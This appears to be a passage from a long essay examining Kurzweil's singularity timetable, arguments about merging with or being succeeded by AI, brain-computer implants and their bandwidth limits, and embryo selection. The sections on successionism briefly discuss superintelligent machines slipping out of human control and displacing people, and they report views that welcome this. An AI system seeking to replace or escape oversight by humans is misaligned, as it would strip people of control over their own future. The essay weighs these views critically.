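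In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the science writer Adam Becker (2025) disputes most of this. Kurzweil supports his law of accelerating returns with a chart of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, that come closer and closer together. Becker thinks the chart mainly reflects how people remember the past. We know far more about the last century than about the tenth, so any list of major events will crowd toward the present. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics and the railroad, which don't fit the pattern. Kurzweil found the same trend in lists from fifteen other sources, but their compilers all looked back from roughly the same point in time.

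Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a real exponential trend, with the number rising about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. But Becker cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that keeping this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Better tools helped engineers build better chips, but the problems got harder faster than the tools improved, and the trend continued because companies spent more.

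A new technology also does not always arrive in time to replace the old one. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes to replace flat silicon chips at about this time, and they have not. Becker's other example is the top speed of human travel, which rose with trains, cars, planes and rockets until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour in 1969. That record still stood when Becker wrote.

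These are good reasons not to call the trend a law, but they do not show that AI will stall. The economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in October 2026. In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always 20 years away. That comparison is hard to defend now that AI progress has sped up.

### The timetable and its record

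Kurzweil's timetable has three main steps:

- By 2029, AI matches human intelligence.
- In the 2030s, people connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our reasoning, to computers in the cloud. Smith gives this date from Kurzweil's latest book. In the 2005 version, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain and make the connection.
- By 2045, the singularity arrives.

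Kurzweil has described the last step in two ways. In 2005, he wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. In 2024, he wrote that "we will extend our minds many millions-fold" by 2045, in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*. The first forecast could come true without any human becoming more intelligent. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), he still stands by both his 2029 date and a millionfold increase by 2045.

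Several of his other forecasts have come due:

| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats a human champion at chess by 2000 | 1990 | Right, in 1997 |
| Drones are common in war by 2009 | 1999 | Right |
| AI passes a basic Turing test, by seeming human in conversation, by 2029 | 1999 | Early: Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that AI had to play down its abilities to seem human |
| $1,000 buys 10 quadrillion calculations a second, his estimate for a brain, by 2020 | 2005 | Wrong: Becker puts personal computers at around a trillion |
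| Medicine can overcome most major diseases and greatly slow aging in the 2010s | 2005 | Wrong |
| The resolution of brain scans doubles about every year | 2005 | Wrong: noninvasive scans of living brains were little better in 2024 than in 2000 |
| Medicine restores Kurzweil to a biological age of 40 by 2024 | 2009 | Apparently wrong |

In 2010, Kurzweil rated his own accuracy at 86 percent. Outside volunteers have rated him much lower, finding his 1999 predictions for 2009 about evenly split between right and wrong. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of his statements about 2019, they judged more than half plainly false. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion of the earlier grading, suggested two reasons for the gap. Readers misunderstand some unclear predictions and grade claims he did not mean to make, most of which turn out false. Other predictions are so vague that only generous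 graders pass them.

Overall, Kurzweil has been good at predicting what computers would do but bad at predicting what medicine and engineering would do inside the body. If brain scans had really doubled in resolution every year from 2005 to 2024, they would be about half a million times sharper. Kurzweil has blamed safety concerns for the slow progress of brain-computer interfaces. He hopes that engineers will soon test such devices on simulated brains, but Becker objects that building the simulation would require the sharper scans that don't yet exist.

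Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, it will not have come by the route Kurzweil expected. He thought researchers would scan the brain, work out its methods and use them to build AI. The same work would have brought them much closer to connecting brains to machines. Instead, companies trained models on enormous amounts of text, which produced capable AI but not a way to connect it to the brain.

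The machines may be far ahead by the time anyone can merge with them, which is a serious problem for the view that humanity will take part in the singularity. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *Should The Future Be Human?* For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a program could beat the program alone. Today the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander expects that humans will have nothing to add to mach
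 thinking in general before merging becomes possible, so people who merge will only be slightly less far behind. But chess players and chess programs share a fixed goal, which is to win. In the rest of life, a person with no skill to add could still contribute her own goals.

### How much of the mind would be human

Kurzweil argued in 2005 that machine intelligence doubles every year while biological intelligence stays essentially the same. He concluded that most of our intelligence would be machine intelligence by the 2030s. If a woman connects her brain to a machine with a thousandth of the brain's capacity, and the machine's capacity doubles every year, then after t years the machine will have 2^t/1000 times the capacity of her brain.

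| Years after connection | Machine part (brain = 1) | Brain's share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.02 | 49% |
| 15 | 33 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,049 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1.07 million | 0.0001% |

She would hardly notice the machine for the first five years. Over the next ten, her brain would go from being almost all of her mind to almost none of it. If the machine began at a millionth of her brain's capacity, all of this would happen only ten years later.

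The table assumes that the machine part never has to wait for the brain. If one percent of her thinking still had to pass through her brain at its old speed, a problem that used to take her 100 hours would take at least one hour, however much the machine improved. Her merged mind could never be more than 100 times as fast. To become a million times as fast, she could leave at most a millionth of the work to her brain. The enormous gains Kurzweil predicts are therefore possible only if the biological part does almost none of the thinking.

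A person who merged with a machine might still take part in the singularity if her brain kept setting the whole mind's goals. But the machine part would have to keep obeying something a thousand times less capable than itself. People would face the same problem with a separate machine, and Altman proposed the merger as a way to avoid it.

Or she might come to think of the machine part as herself, because it held her memories and continued her projects. She would then care no more about how little of her thinking her brain did than adults care about how little of theirs dates from childhood. But the philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), warns that after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you".

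### Being enlarged and being succeeded

In the same Fortune article, Kurzweil made a claim that does not depend on connecting brains to machines. He said that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine. AI "did not come from Mars", he said, and creating it was "a way of us expanding who we are". He called expanding how we think "the definition of humans".

Kurzweil applies to AI the same test by which he called the merged world "still human". Under this test, any growth in AI is human growth, so humanity is guaranteed to take part in the singularity. But the argument uses "we" first for the species, which built AI, and then for individual people, and it does not follow that any of them can think what an AI thinks. Unlike his forecast of a brain linked to the cloud in the 2030s, which could turn out to be false, his definition of AI as human would hold even if AI outlived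 every person on Earth. Altman argued similarly in 2017, when he wrote that the merge "has already started" and cited people's dependence on their phones as evidence, according to Dazed's *Braaains*.

Kurzweil's use of "we" has some merit. People say "we" landed on the Moon, although only twelve people walked on it, and science has always been known by humanity collectively rather than by any one person. But people can share in achievements and knowledge this way only if they still exist.

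A person is enlarged if she can do or understand more than before and can use the new ability for her own purposes. She is succeeded if something else does these things after her, however much it owes to her. Glasses improve a woman's sight, but her daughter's good eyes do not. One way to tell the difference is to imagine the person gone. Without the woman, the glasses would be useless, but her daughter would see as well as ever. In the example of the merged mind, losing the brain after five years would leave 3 percent of the mind's capacity, but losing it after twenty would leave 99.9 percent. Enlargement can therefore turn into succession without anyone being able to say when.

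### The case for successors

Some people accept that machines will succeed us and are glad of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children". In 1987 he predicted that machines would transcend everything we know, and that "we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). Moravec also expected people to move their own minds into machines, so some humans might live on among their successors.

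Musk expresses the same idea by comparing humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing more to do. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". According to Torres (2026) in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Musk posted on October 5, 2026, that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

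Musk did not write that people should disappear, and two weeks later he described a future that still included them. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not expect to keep final control over a vastly superior mind. He said it might treat them as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. Musk wants to make AI curious and truth-seeking so that it will find human civilization worth keeping. This future is closest to isolation, one of the four outcomes Chalmers listed.

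Ginevra Davis offers a fuller defense of the successor view in Arena's *The Silicon Man*. She argues that the successors of today's models would not be alien minds, because today's models learn from trillions of pieces of human writing, including novels, textbooks and stray posts. People have always worked for descendants whose lives they would find strange, she says, as immigrants did when they arrived at Ellis Island and left their cultures behind to give their children a better life. She adds that greater minds might find a meaning in the universe that ours are too small to discover.

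The best argument for the view builds on the comparison with children. Other people will replace everyone now alive in any case. If a life is valuable because of what someone feels, knows and does, it should not matter whether the next generation is made of carbon or silicon.

This argument works only if the machines have lives of that kind. If they feel nothing, a galaxy full of them could be worth very little by the same standard. The comparison with children is also imperfect, because parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, whereas a successor that took the land and energy people live on would be more like a conqueror. Having served a greater purpose is not enough either. Davis herself recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which humans learn that aliens bred them for food. They would know their purpose, but few would embrace it as the meaning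 of their lives.

### Objections to replacement

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the merger view and the successor view are more similar than they look. Advocates of the merger want posthumans who are transformed versions of us, while advocates of successors would let separate machines displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Under both plans, Torres argues, humans would create or become a new kind of being, which would then replace humanity.

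Someone could accept the first step and reject the second, which would mean that unaltered people live alongside the new beings. Torres considers this implausible because unaltered people would be useless to the new beings and would consume resources that those beings could use for something else.

Posthumans might keep us because they cared about us. People look after aging parents and protect forests without expecting anything in return. A posthuman who used to be human might also have a brother who stayed human. Such ties make Torres's argument weaker against a merger than against separate machines, which would have none. But protected forests shrink when someone wants the land badly enough, and family feeling may not last for centuries.

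Torres also objects that hardly any of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligent machines to take over, and doubts that they would change their minds if they understood the promises better. A small group would then be imposing even a wonderful successor on everyone else. In 2017, Altman wrote that people could either merge with machines or "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". He now tells the public that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them", according to The Nation (2026).

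*Why I Am Not a Successionist* makes a more personal objection, which applies however good the successors are. It expresses a preference for one's own kind, and rejects having family members killed or sterilized to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. Those who favor successors can reply that this is prejudice, and Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly once called Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans first. But most people do not consider it prejudice to love their own children more than cleverer ones. The paper would accept human improvement if it were extremely gradual.

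*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers an explanation of why the successor view spreads. People who build something they believe is dangerous feel a tension, which they can relieve by deciding that replacement would be good. This is a reason to be suspicious when AI developers hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

### The singularity as a religious hope

Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Becker reports that Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and other papers. Kurzweil expects a future AI to use them, along with DNA from near the grave and other people's memories, to create a program that talks like his father.

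Promises like this have led many critics to see the singularity as a religious hope. *We Are the Borg*, a review in The American Scholar, remarks that Kurzweil always capitalizes the word, "like the Rapture". Some Christians believe that in the Rapture God will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The New Republic's reviewer calls Kurzweil the most prominent spokesman for "AI messianism". Wright describes transhumanism as a "quasi-religion" among powerful people in the technology industry. Transhumanists believe that technology will free people from biological limits, including death.

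Kurzweil does not entirely reject the comparison to religion. In 2005 he called evolution "a spiritual process" because, he said, it moves toward greater intelligence, beauty and love, which believers say God has without limit. Asked whether he was trying to play God, he said he was trying to play a human, because humans solve problems. Philosophy Now's review, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, denies that he is a "cyber cult guru" and praises his extensive notes.

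A forecast can resemble a religious hope and still be true, just as people dreamed of flying long before anyone built an airplane. But the resemblance is a reason to consider the forecaster's motives. Kurzweil hopes to escape death and talk to his father again, which gives him a reason to prefer early dates. He will be about 81 in 2029, when he expects medicine to start giving back a year of life for every year that passes, and about 97 in 2045, when he expects the singularity.

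Kurzweil deserves credit for giving dates that outsiders can check, which most religious hopes lack. Outsiders cannot check his claim that AI is already humanity expanding, so that claim is closer to a statement of faith.

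## Joining through AI tools and brain implants

People can begin to join the singularity without surgery, by using computers to help them think. This is the simplest form of intelligence amplification, and in 1993 Vinge thought it was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing. He argued that each time people get better at finding or sharing information, they have in some sense increased their intelligence beyond its natural level. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

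Vinge wanted researchers to take using computers to amplify human intelligence as seriously as others took AI. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost every human player, but he doubted that anyone had done much work on what a person could achieve with one. He also proposed decision software that users could guide as well as consult, and office networks that would turn a group of people into a "combination organism". He thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and might bring about the singularity first.

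Teams of humans and chess programs did well for a while. Garry Kasparov played an early match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998, in which each player used a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, in a field that included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs knew less about chess but were better at working with their programs. As Scott Alexander noted, the programs later improved so much that a grandmaster could no longer contribute anything.

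### What people and AI achieve together

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, measured both differences across 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract 1,955 results. Their earlier analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI. Both papers use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

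| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it, and a g of −0.35 means that the average team does better than only about 36 percent of solo attempts by its stronger member. The 2024 paper points out that most people who recommend such teams assume the team will beat both of its members, since otherwise they would use the better one alone.

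A person can make an AI's results worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and a doctor overrules it 15 times. If she corrects five of its mistakes and changes ten of its right answers to wrong ones, the team gets 85 right. To improve on the AI's results, she has to know when it is wrong, which is harder than being a good doctor. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained most from AI when it was better than they were on their own, but someone who just copied its answers would show the same gain. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though the studies don't establish that this was the cause.

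Human-AI teams may trail the better of the person or AI working alone by less than the analysis suggests. Only 171 of the results include a test of the AI alone, and choosing the better of two scores after measuring them tends to favor whichever was lucky. Results also varied enormously between experiments. However, the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI systems in them are probably weaker than today's, and a stronger AI would usually leave less for a person to correct.

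These experiments also begin with a task a researcher has already chosen, so they can't measure what a person contributes by deciding what is worth doing.

Paid work is a broader test because clients want a finished job. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21 percent.

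For the other 59 percent or so of the projects, a client would still need a person or a better model. A person working with Fable 5.2 on those projects could produce something the model could not produce alone, as the chess teams once did. But the best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, and in chess, human partners eventually stopped improving on the machine's play. When people take part in the singularity through AI tools, their wishes may still guide the work long after their skill has stopped improving it.

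### How an implant reads a brain

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to connect people to computers more directly. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson says his aim is to make sure humans can keep pace with superintelligent AI. The idea is that people fall behind partly because typing, talking and reading are slow, and that a brain-computer interface could remove the delay.

This kind of brain implant works in three steps. First, electrodes placed close to neurons record their electrical pulses, which last about a thousandth of a second. Next, a paralyzed man tries to move his hand to the left, or a woman who has lost her speech tries to say a sentence shown on a screen, and software learns which pattern of pulses goes with each attempt. Finally, when the pattern for "left" appears again, the software moves a cursor left. It can also produce text or a synthetic voice, or move a robot arm.

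Placing electrodes close to neurons requires surgery. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, paralyzed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became Neuralink's first patient on January 28, 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The threads lead to a device the size of a quarter that sends the signals wirelessly to a computer. In the weeks after the operation, some of the threads slipped out of place and the device lost part of its signal. Engineers compensated by changing the software.

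More electrodes can give a clearer signal, but Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that every thread pushed into the cortex displaces tissue. The American company Synchron avoids this with the Stentrode, a mesh tube studded with electrodes. A surgeon slides it up through the jugular vein in the neck until it rests in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, without opening the skull.

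The drawback is a less detailed signal, because the electrodes record through the wall of the blood vessel. According to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), the Stentrode picks up signals with an average bandwidth of 233 hertz, stable over 12 months. That bandwidth is too low to distinguish the pulse of a single neuron, so the device records the combined activity of many. The article argues that better AI software can hardly make up for what the electrodes don't record.

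### Writing information in

Everything described so far carries information out of the brain. If Arbaugh asks an AI a question with his implant, he still reads the answer on a screen. The implant lets him move a cursor, and the AI remains outside his brain, though Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

Putting information into the brain is much harder than reading it out. Engineers can make neurons fire with a small electric current, or with light if they have made the neurons sensitive to it. But to put a thought in someone's head, they would need to know which neurons to activate and in what order, and this differs from person to person.

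Connecting a device to the brain is easiest where the brain's own wiring is simple. In the retina, neighboring cells respond to neighboring points in the scene, so a pattern of stimulation can work roughly like a picture. In the interview *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, Hodak describes a retinal implant for people whose light-sensing cells have died. He says patients who could not read any of an eye chart can read all of it with the implant, and that it doesn't matter why the cells died as long as the visual information gets back into the brain.

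Restoring sight through the brain itself is at an earlier stage. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a trial for people with severe vision impairment as upcoming, and reports that the company has put a visual implant into a blind cat called Kaya. Shani Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company CorTec, stimulated the brain to help recovery and also let the patient control a computer by thought. CorTec's chief executive says this is the first known case of one device doing both, but stimulating a damaged brain to help it recover is far from transmitting an idea to it.

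Neuralink also has a patent, granted on November 17, 2026, for an interface made partly of living cells. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would send fibers into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record the activity of these added neurons, and light would send signals to them. If it worked, the brain would make its own connections, so nobody would have to push a wire next to each neuron. Getting a patent doesn't require showing that the method works in people.

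Vinge also wrote in 1993 that adding a new path into the brain would be far harder than feeding a signal into an existing one, such as the optic nerve, which would already be hard. He was certain that putting a grid of fast receivers into a brain would not be enough. He suggested that a brain might learn to use such a grid if it grew up with one, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. If he was right, adults would be poor candidates for enhancement. According to Olson, Alexandr Wang, the American technology executive who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, has said he wants to wait to have children until Neuralink or something like it is available.

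### Who has an implant

Most people with implants have taken part in small, early trials. A company needs a large study, called a pivotal trial, before it can ask a regulator for permission to sell a device.

| Device | Route to the brain | People implanted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Threads in the cortex | More than 30 | Cleared to begin a pivotal trial |
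| Synchron Stentrode | Through a vein | 10 with the first version | Recruitment for the second version paused |
| Paradromics Connexus | Electrodes in the cortex | First long-term implant in June 2026 | Early feasibility study |

Neuralink announced on November 25 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its pivotal trial, called LINK. Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial will enroll people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman cautions in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA approved the study, not the implant. Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will run.

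Synchron once looked likely to have the first FDA-approved brain-computer interface (BCI). In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a pivotal trial for that year. On November 12, Synchron paused recruitment for its trial of the implant's second version in the United States, Australia and Canada because of a problem with the lead, the wire that connects the electrodes in the blood vessel to the electronics elsewhere in the body. Synchron said it had found no safety problem, and the FDA had not ordered the pause. According to Huxiu, the company had raised $345 million, and the longest-serving of its first ten implants had lasted more than five years.

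Chinese teams are also testing implants in people. In October 2023, surgeons in Beijing implanted NEO, whose electrodes rest outside the brain's protective membrane. In March 2025, a Shanghai team put flexible threads made by StairMed into a patient.

Sam Altman co-founded Merge Labs, a company in the field whose approach differs from Neuralink's implanted chip. OpenAI has invested about $250 million in it, according to *My First Real AI Nervous Moment*, a post on the writer James Altucher's blog.

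The risks of brain implants are hard to quantify. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published studies and found reports of neurological problems and wound complications around the time of surgery, side effects of stimulation, and devices that changed over time. With implants in blood vessels, doctors also have to check that the vessel stays open. When a device stopped working, some participants lost an ability they had come to depend on. Tu could not say which type of implant was safest, because the groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and long-term follow-up was incomplete.

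Small trials of brain implants can miss serious risks. If a company implants 30 people and none of them has a stroke, the true risk of stroke could still be as high as about 10 percent. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 people without a stroke. Someone who cannot move or speak may reasonably accept a risk of a few percent, but few healthy people would accept it to save time typing.

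Durability takes even longer to test. In October, Paradromics (2026) reported more than four years of stable recordings in two sheep, using electrodes like those in its human device. Someone who got an implant at 30 would want it to last ten times as long, or would have to expect several operations.

### Restoring an ability and adding one

Brain implants have already helped some patients speak and work. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, could not talk at all. Two years later, he could talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). His implant, from the BrainGate trial, picks up his attempts to speak and turns them into a computer voice. Before he got an implant, Arbaugh moved a cursor with a stick in his mouth. He says on Neuralink's site that the implant helped him find work, and that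 writing that sentence almost made him cry.

Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first patient, a Michigan woman in her sixties with a disease like ALS, had used her implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. When the researchers first turned the system on for unscripted speech, she said, "Okay, I have a lot to say." The company had received FDA permission for the study in November 2025.

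These people all gained an ability that most others already have. Being able to talk on the phone is an enormous gain for someone who couldn't, but a computer voice would add nothing for a healthy person who can already speak. An implant counts as enhancement only if it lets someone do more than a healthy person can do with a keyboard, a microphone and the same AI.

So far, brain implants control a computer about as well as a mouse does. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh reached 8 bits a second in a cursor-control test, while its own engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. That was an early device, and newer ones may well beat a mouse, but somewhat faster cursor control would do little to make a user superintelligent.

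The more ambitious prospect is to read thoughts that never reach the muscles. Paradromics found that its patient's brain activity differed between trying to speak and only imagining it. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that a patient in Neuralink's speech trial can produce words by imagining them, in a copy of the voice they had before their illness. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, says his company is building a "conduit between human intention and AI" that will let users query and control AI models more effectively. The size of that improvement depends on how quickly people form intentions.

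### How much a faster link could carry

In 1993, Vinge thought a brain link carrying 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Connecting to the optic nerve might allow about a million bits a second, but engineers would first need to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes precisely.

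People seem to produce far less. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, draws on *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, in which Zheng and Meister surveyed how quickly people handle information in tasks from typing to memory games and found a typical rate of about 10 bits a second. Their measure counts only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard they press it.

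A fast typist produces about 10 bits of information a second. Typing 120 words a minute comes to about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average. The last letters of a long word, for example, are often easy to guess.

At 10 bits a second, a person deliberately expresses 36,000 bits in an hour. A link of 100 bits a second could carry that in six minutes, and a megabit link in 0.036 seconds. The megabit link could carry everything a person deliberately expressed in eighty years, at sixteen hours a day, in less than five hours. If the person sent that output as they produced it, the link would be idle 99.999 percent of the time.

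If these figures are right, the brain is the bottleneck, and most of the capacity of a wider link would go unused. Zheng and Meister suggest, half joking, that someone typing through a Neuralink with an enormous number of electrodes might eventually communicate about as fast as someone making a phone call. An implant could not make people think faster, though it could still save the time it takes to move a hand or correct a misread word.

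This limit would make it hard for people to keep up with machines, even with implants. Suppose a city's software makes ten million small decisions a day, and an official with a perfect implant has to approve or reject each one. Even if she needed no time to understand them, her answers would add up to ten million bits. At 10 bits a second, she would need more than eleven days without sleep to get through one day's decisions.

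But people don't need to approve everything to be in charge. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when both speakers share a language, a history and a situation. An instruction such as "build the hospital where the old school was" takes only a few dozen bits but can direct years of work. So 10 bits a second is plenty for setting goals, though much too little for following what a superintelligence does to achieve them. Following that work is how a person would notice that a goal needs changing.

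One reply to the bottleneck argument is that Zheng and Meister measured people who were using their hands, mouths and eyes, so the slowness may lie in the body. The brain could have a faster stream of thought that no one has measured. Jiang accepts this possibility but doubts that the stream is faster by orders of magnitude. Across mammals, brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, while brain rhythms have kept almost the same timing. Jiang cites a suggestion by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki that the body may set the brain's timing, because muscles work at much the same speed in all mammals. That is a reason to expect thought and action to run at similar speeds, but it doesn't show what a brain could do if it no longer had to wait for a body.

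Another reply is that the brain contains much more than a person ever expresses, and an implant could read some of it directly. It might detect a word she is about to use, doubt, tiredness or the moment she notices a mistake. Software could then guess what she wants without her having to spell it out. Jiang agrees that this would bring real gains, but compares such an implant to a wiretap on the brain, because much of what it reads is not anything the person has decided to say. It may pick up one of several words she is considering, or an action she is about to call off.

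The user has to confirm what the implant reads, which takes time. A designer could speed things up by letting the software act before she confirms. If it acts correctly, she gets what she wanted sooner. But the more often it acts without her, the less of what happens is her own doing, so the faster link doesn't bring her any closer to taking part.

Sighted people already have a link into the brain that can carry roughly a megabit per second, by Vinge's estimate of the optic nerve's capacity, so an implant with the same capacity may add little. A person who reads 300 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second, or roughly 25 bits of text. If the pages went by a thousand times faster, her eyes would still receive the light, but she would understand none of the words.

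Jiang argues that people can't skip learning a skill that involves the body by loading it into the brain like a file, as some hope to do. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, and would not fit anyone else's. Brain stimulation might help a student learn faster, but she would still have to practice. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be written into the brain.

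The strongest reply in defense of the merger view is that the bottleneck of 10 bits a second applies only to a person's output. Different parts of one brain exchange vastly more than that, without anyone choosing each message. If a machine could join the brain as another part, as Kurzweil hopes his cloud neocortex will, the slow rate of deliberate choice would not limit the traffic between them. A person might have ideas from the machine with no more sense of where they came from than people have about their ideas now.

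Jiang's argument doesn't rule this out. But it would require writing rich information into a healthy brain and having the brain learn to use it, which no implant has yet done. It would also change what the person contributes. If an idea came from the machine and surfaced in her mind, it would be hers in the sense that she was aware of it, but she might be unable to tell whether she would have agreed with the reasons behind it.

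### Whether competition would push people into it

D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, expects most people to get an implant, even if they dislike the idea now. "Someone you work with will get it first," he told the audience at the TED 2026 conference in Vancouver, according to an article shared by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He predicts that others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". TED's summary of the talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, says he bases his case on evolutionary biology and urges people to "eat the AI".

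In 2017, Altman argued for merging with AI as a means of survival. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports his suggestion that the merger might begin gently, with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. On that view, the smartphone is an early stage of the merger as well as a comparison for the implant.

Phoenix is right that people often adopt a technology because others have. One company that answers its customers by email can force its rivals to do the same, even if they all preferred letters. Brain implants could spread the same way and leave people worse off. If only one lawyer in a firm has an implant, she may win more cases. Once all the lawyers have one, they will have undergone brain surgery without gaining an advantage over each other.

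According to the article that reports Phoenix's talk, there is "good reason to be skeptical" that such a change is imminent, and the state of the technology supports this view. An implant requires surgery, whereas people could buy a smartphone in an afternoon and leave it at home the next day. Current implant trials are for people with severe illnesses, and Neuralink has only just received permission for its pivotal trial. During the year before that, the best AI agents went from completing almost none of the Remote Labor Index's projects to completing two in five.

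Phoenix's argument also works only if an implant gives people a large advantage over colleagues who use the same AI without one. Suppose a lawyer takes 30 seconds to type a question and five minutes to read and think about the answer. An implant that sent the question instantly would save her 9 percent of her time. That might matter in a close contest, but a colleague could probably gain as much by learning to ask better questions. The advantage would be large only if the implant helped her understand the answer, which again depends on writing information into the brain.

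In the experiments that also tested AI alone, teams of a human and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. A firm that found its AI did better alone than with its lawyers could let the AI do the work instead of paying for a lawyer's implant.

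## Joining through biological enhancement

Biology might improve the brain itself, whereas Neuralink and its rivals add a machine to it. In 1993, Vinge listed biological enhancement as the last of four routes to superhuman intelligence. Parents can already choose among embryos by genetic score, and adults can take drugs that sharpen their attention. A few companies hope to edit embryos.

### How parents choose an embryo

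During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs in a laboratory and place an embryo in the womb. Before choosing which embryo to use, a clinic can remove a few cells from each one and have a company read their DNA. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. The company adds up these effects to give each embryo a polygenic score, a forecast of the child's IQ compared with that of its possible siblings.

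Embryo selection changes which child the parents have, but it doesn't make any embryo, or the parents themselves, more intelligent.

Nucleus Genomics, a company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, eye color and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 it put posters in the New York subway that promised "a smarter baby". Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, reports that a scientist at Nucleus's competitor Herasight claimed gains of up to 9 IQ points. The broadcaster Kim Komando titled her November episode on Herasight *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026). Ten years earlier, the independent writer Gwern Branwen estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that scoring would cost a couple already having IVF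 about $1,500, plus $200 per embryo. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are buying a possible advantage that others can't afford.

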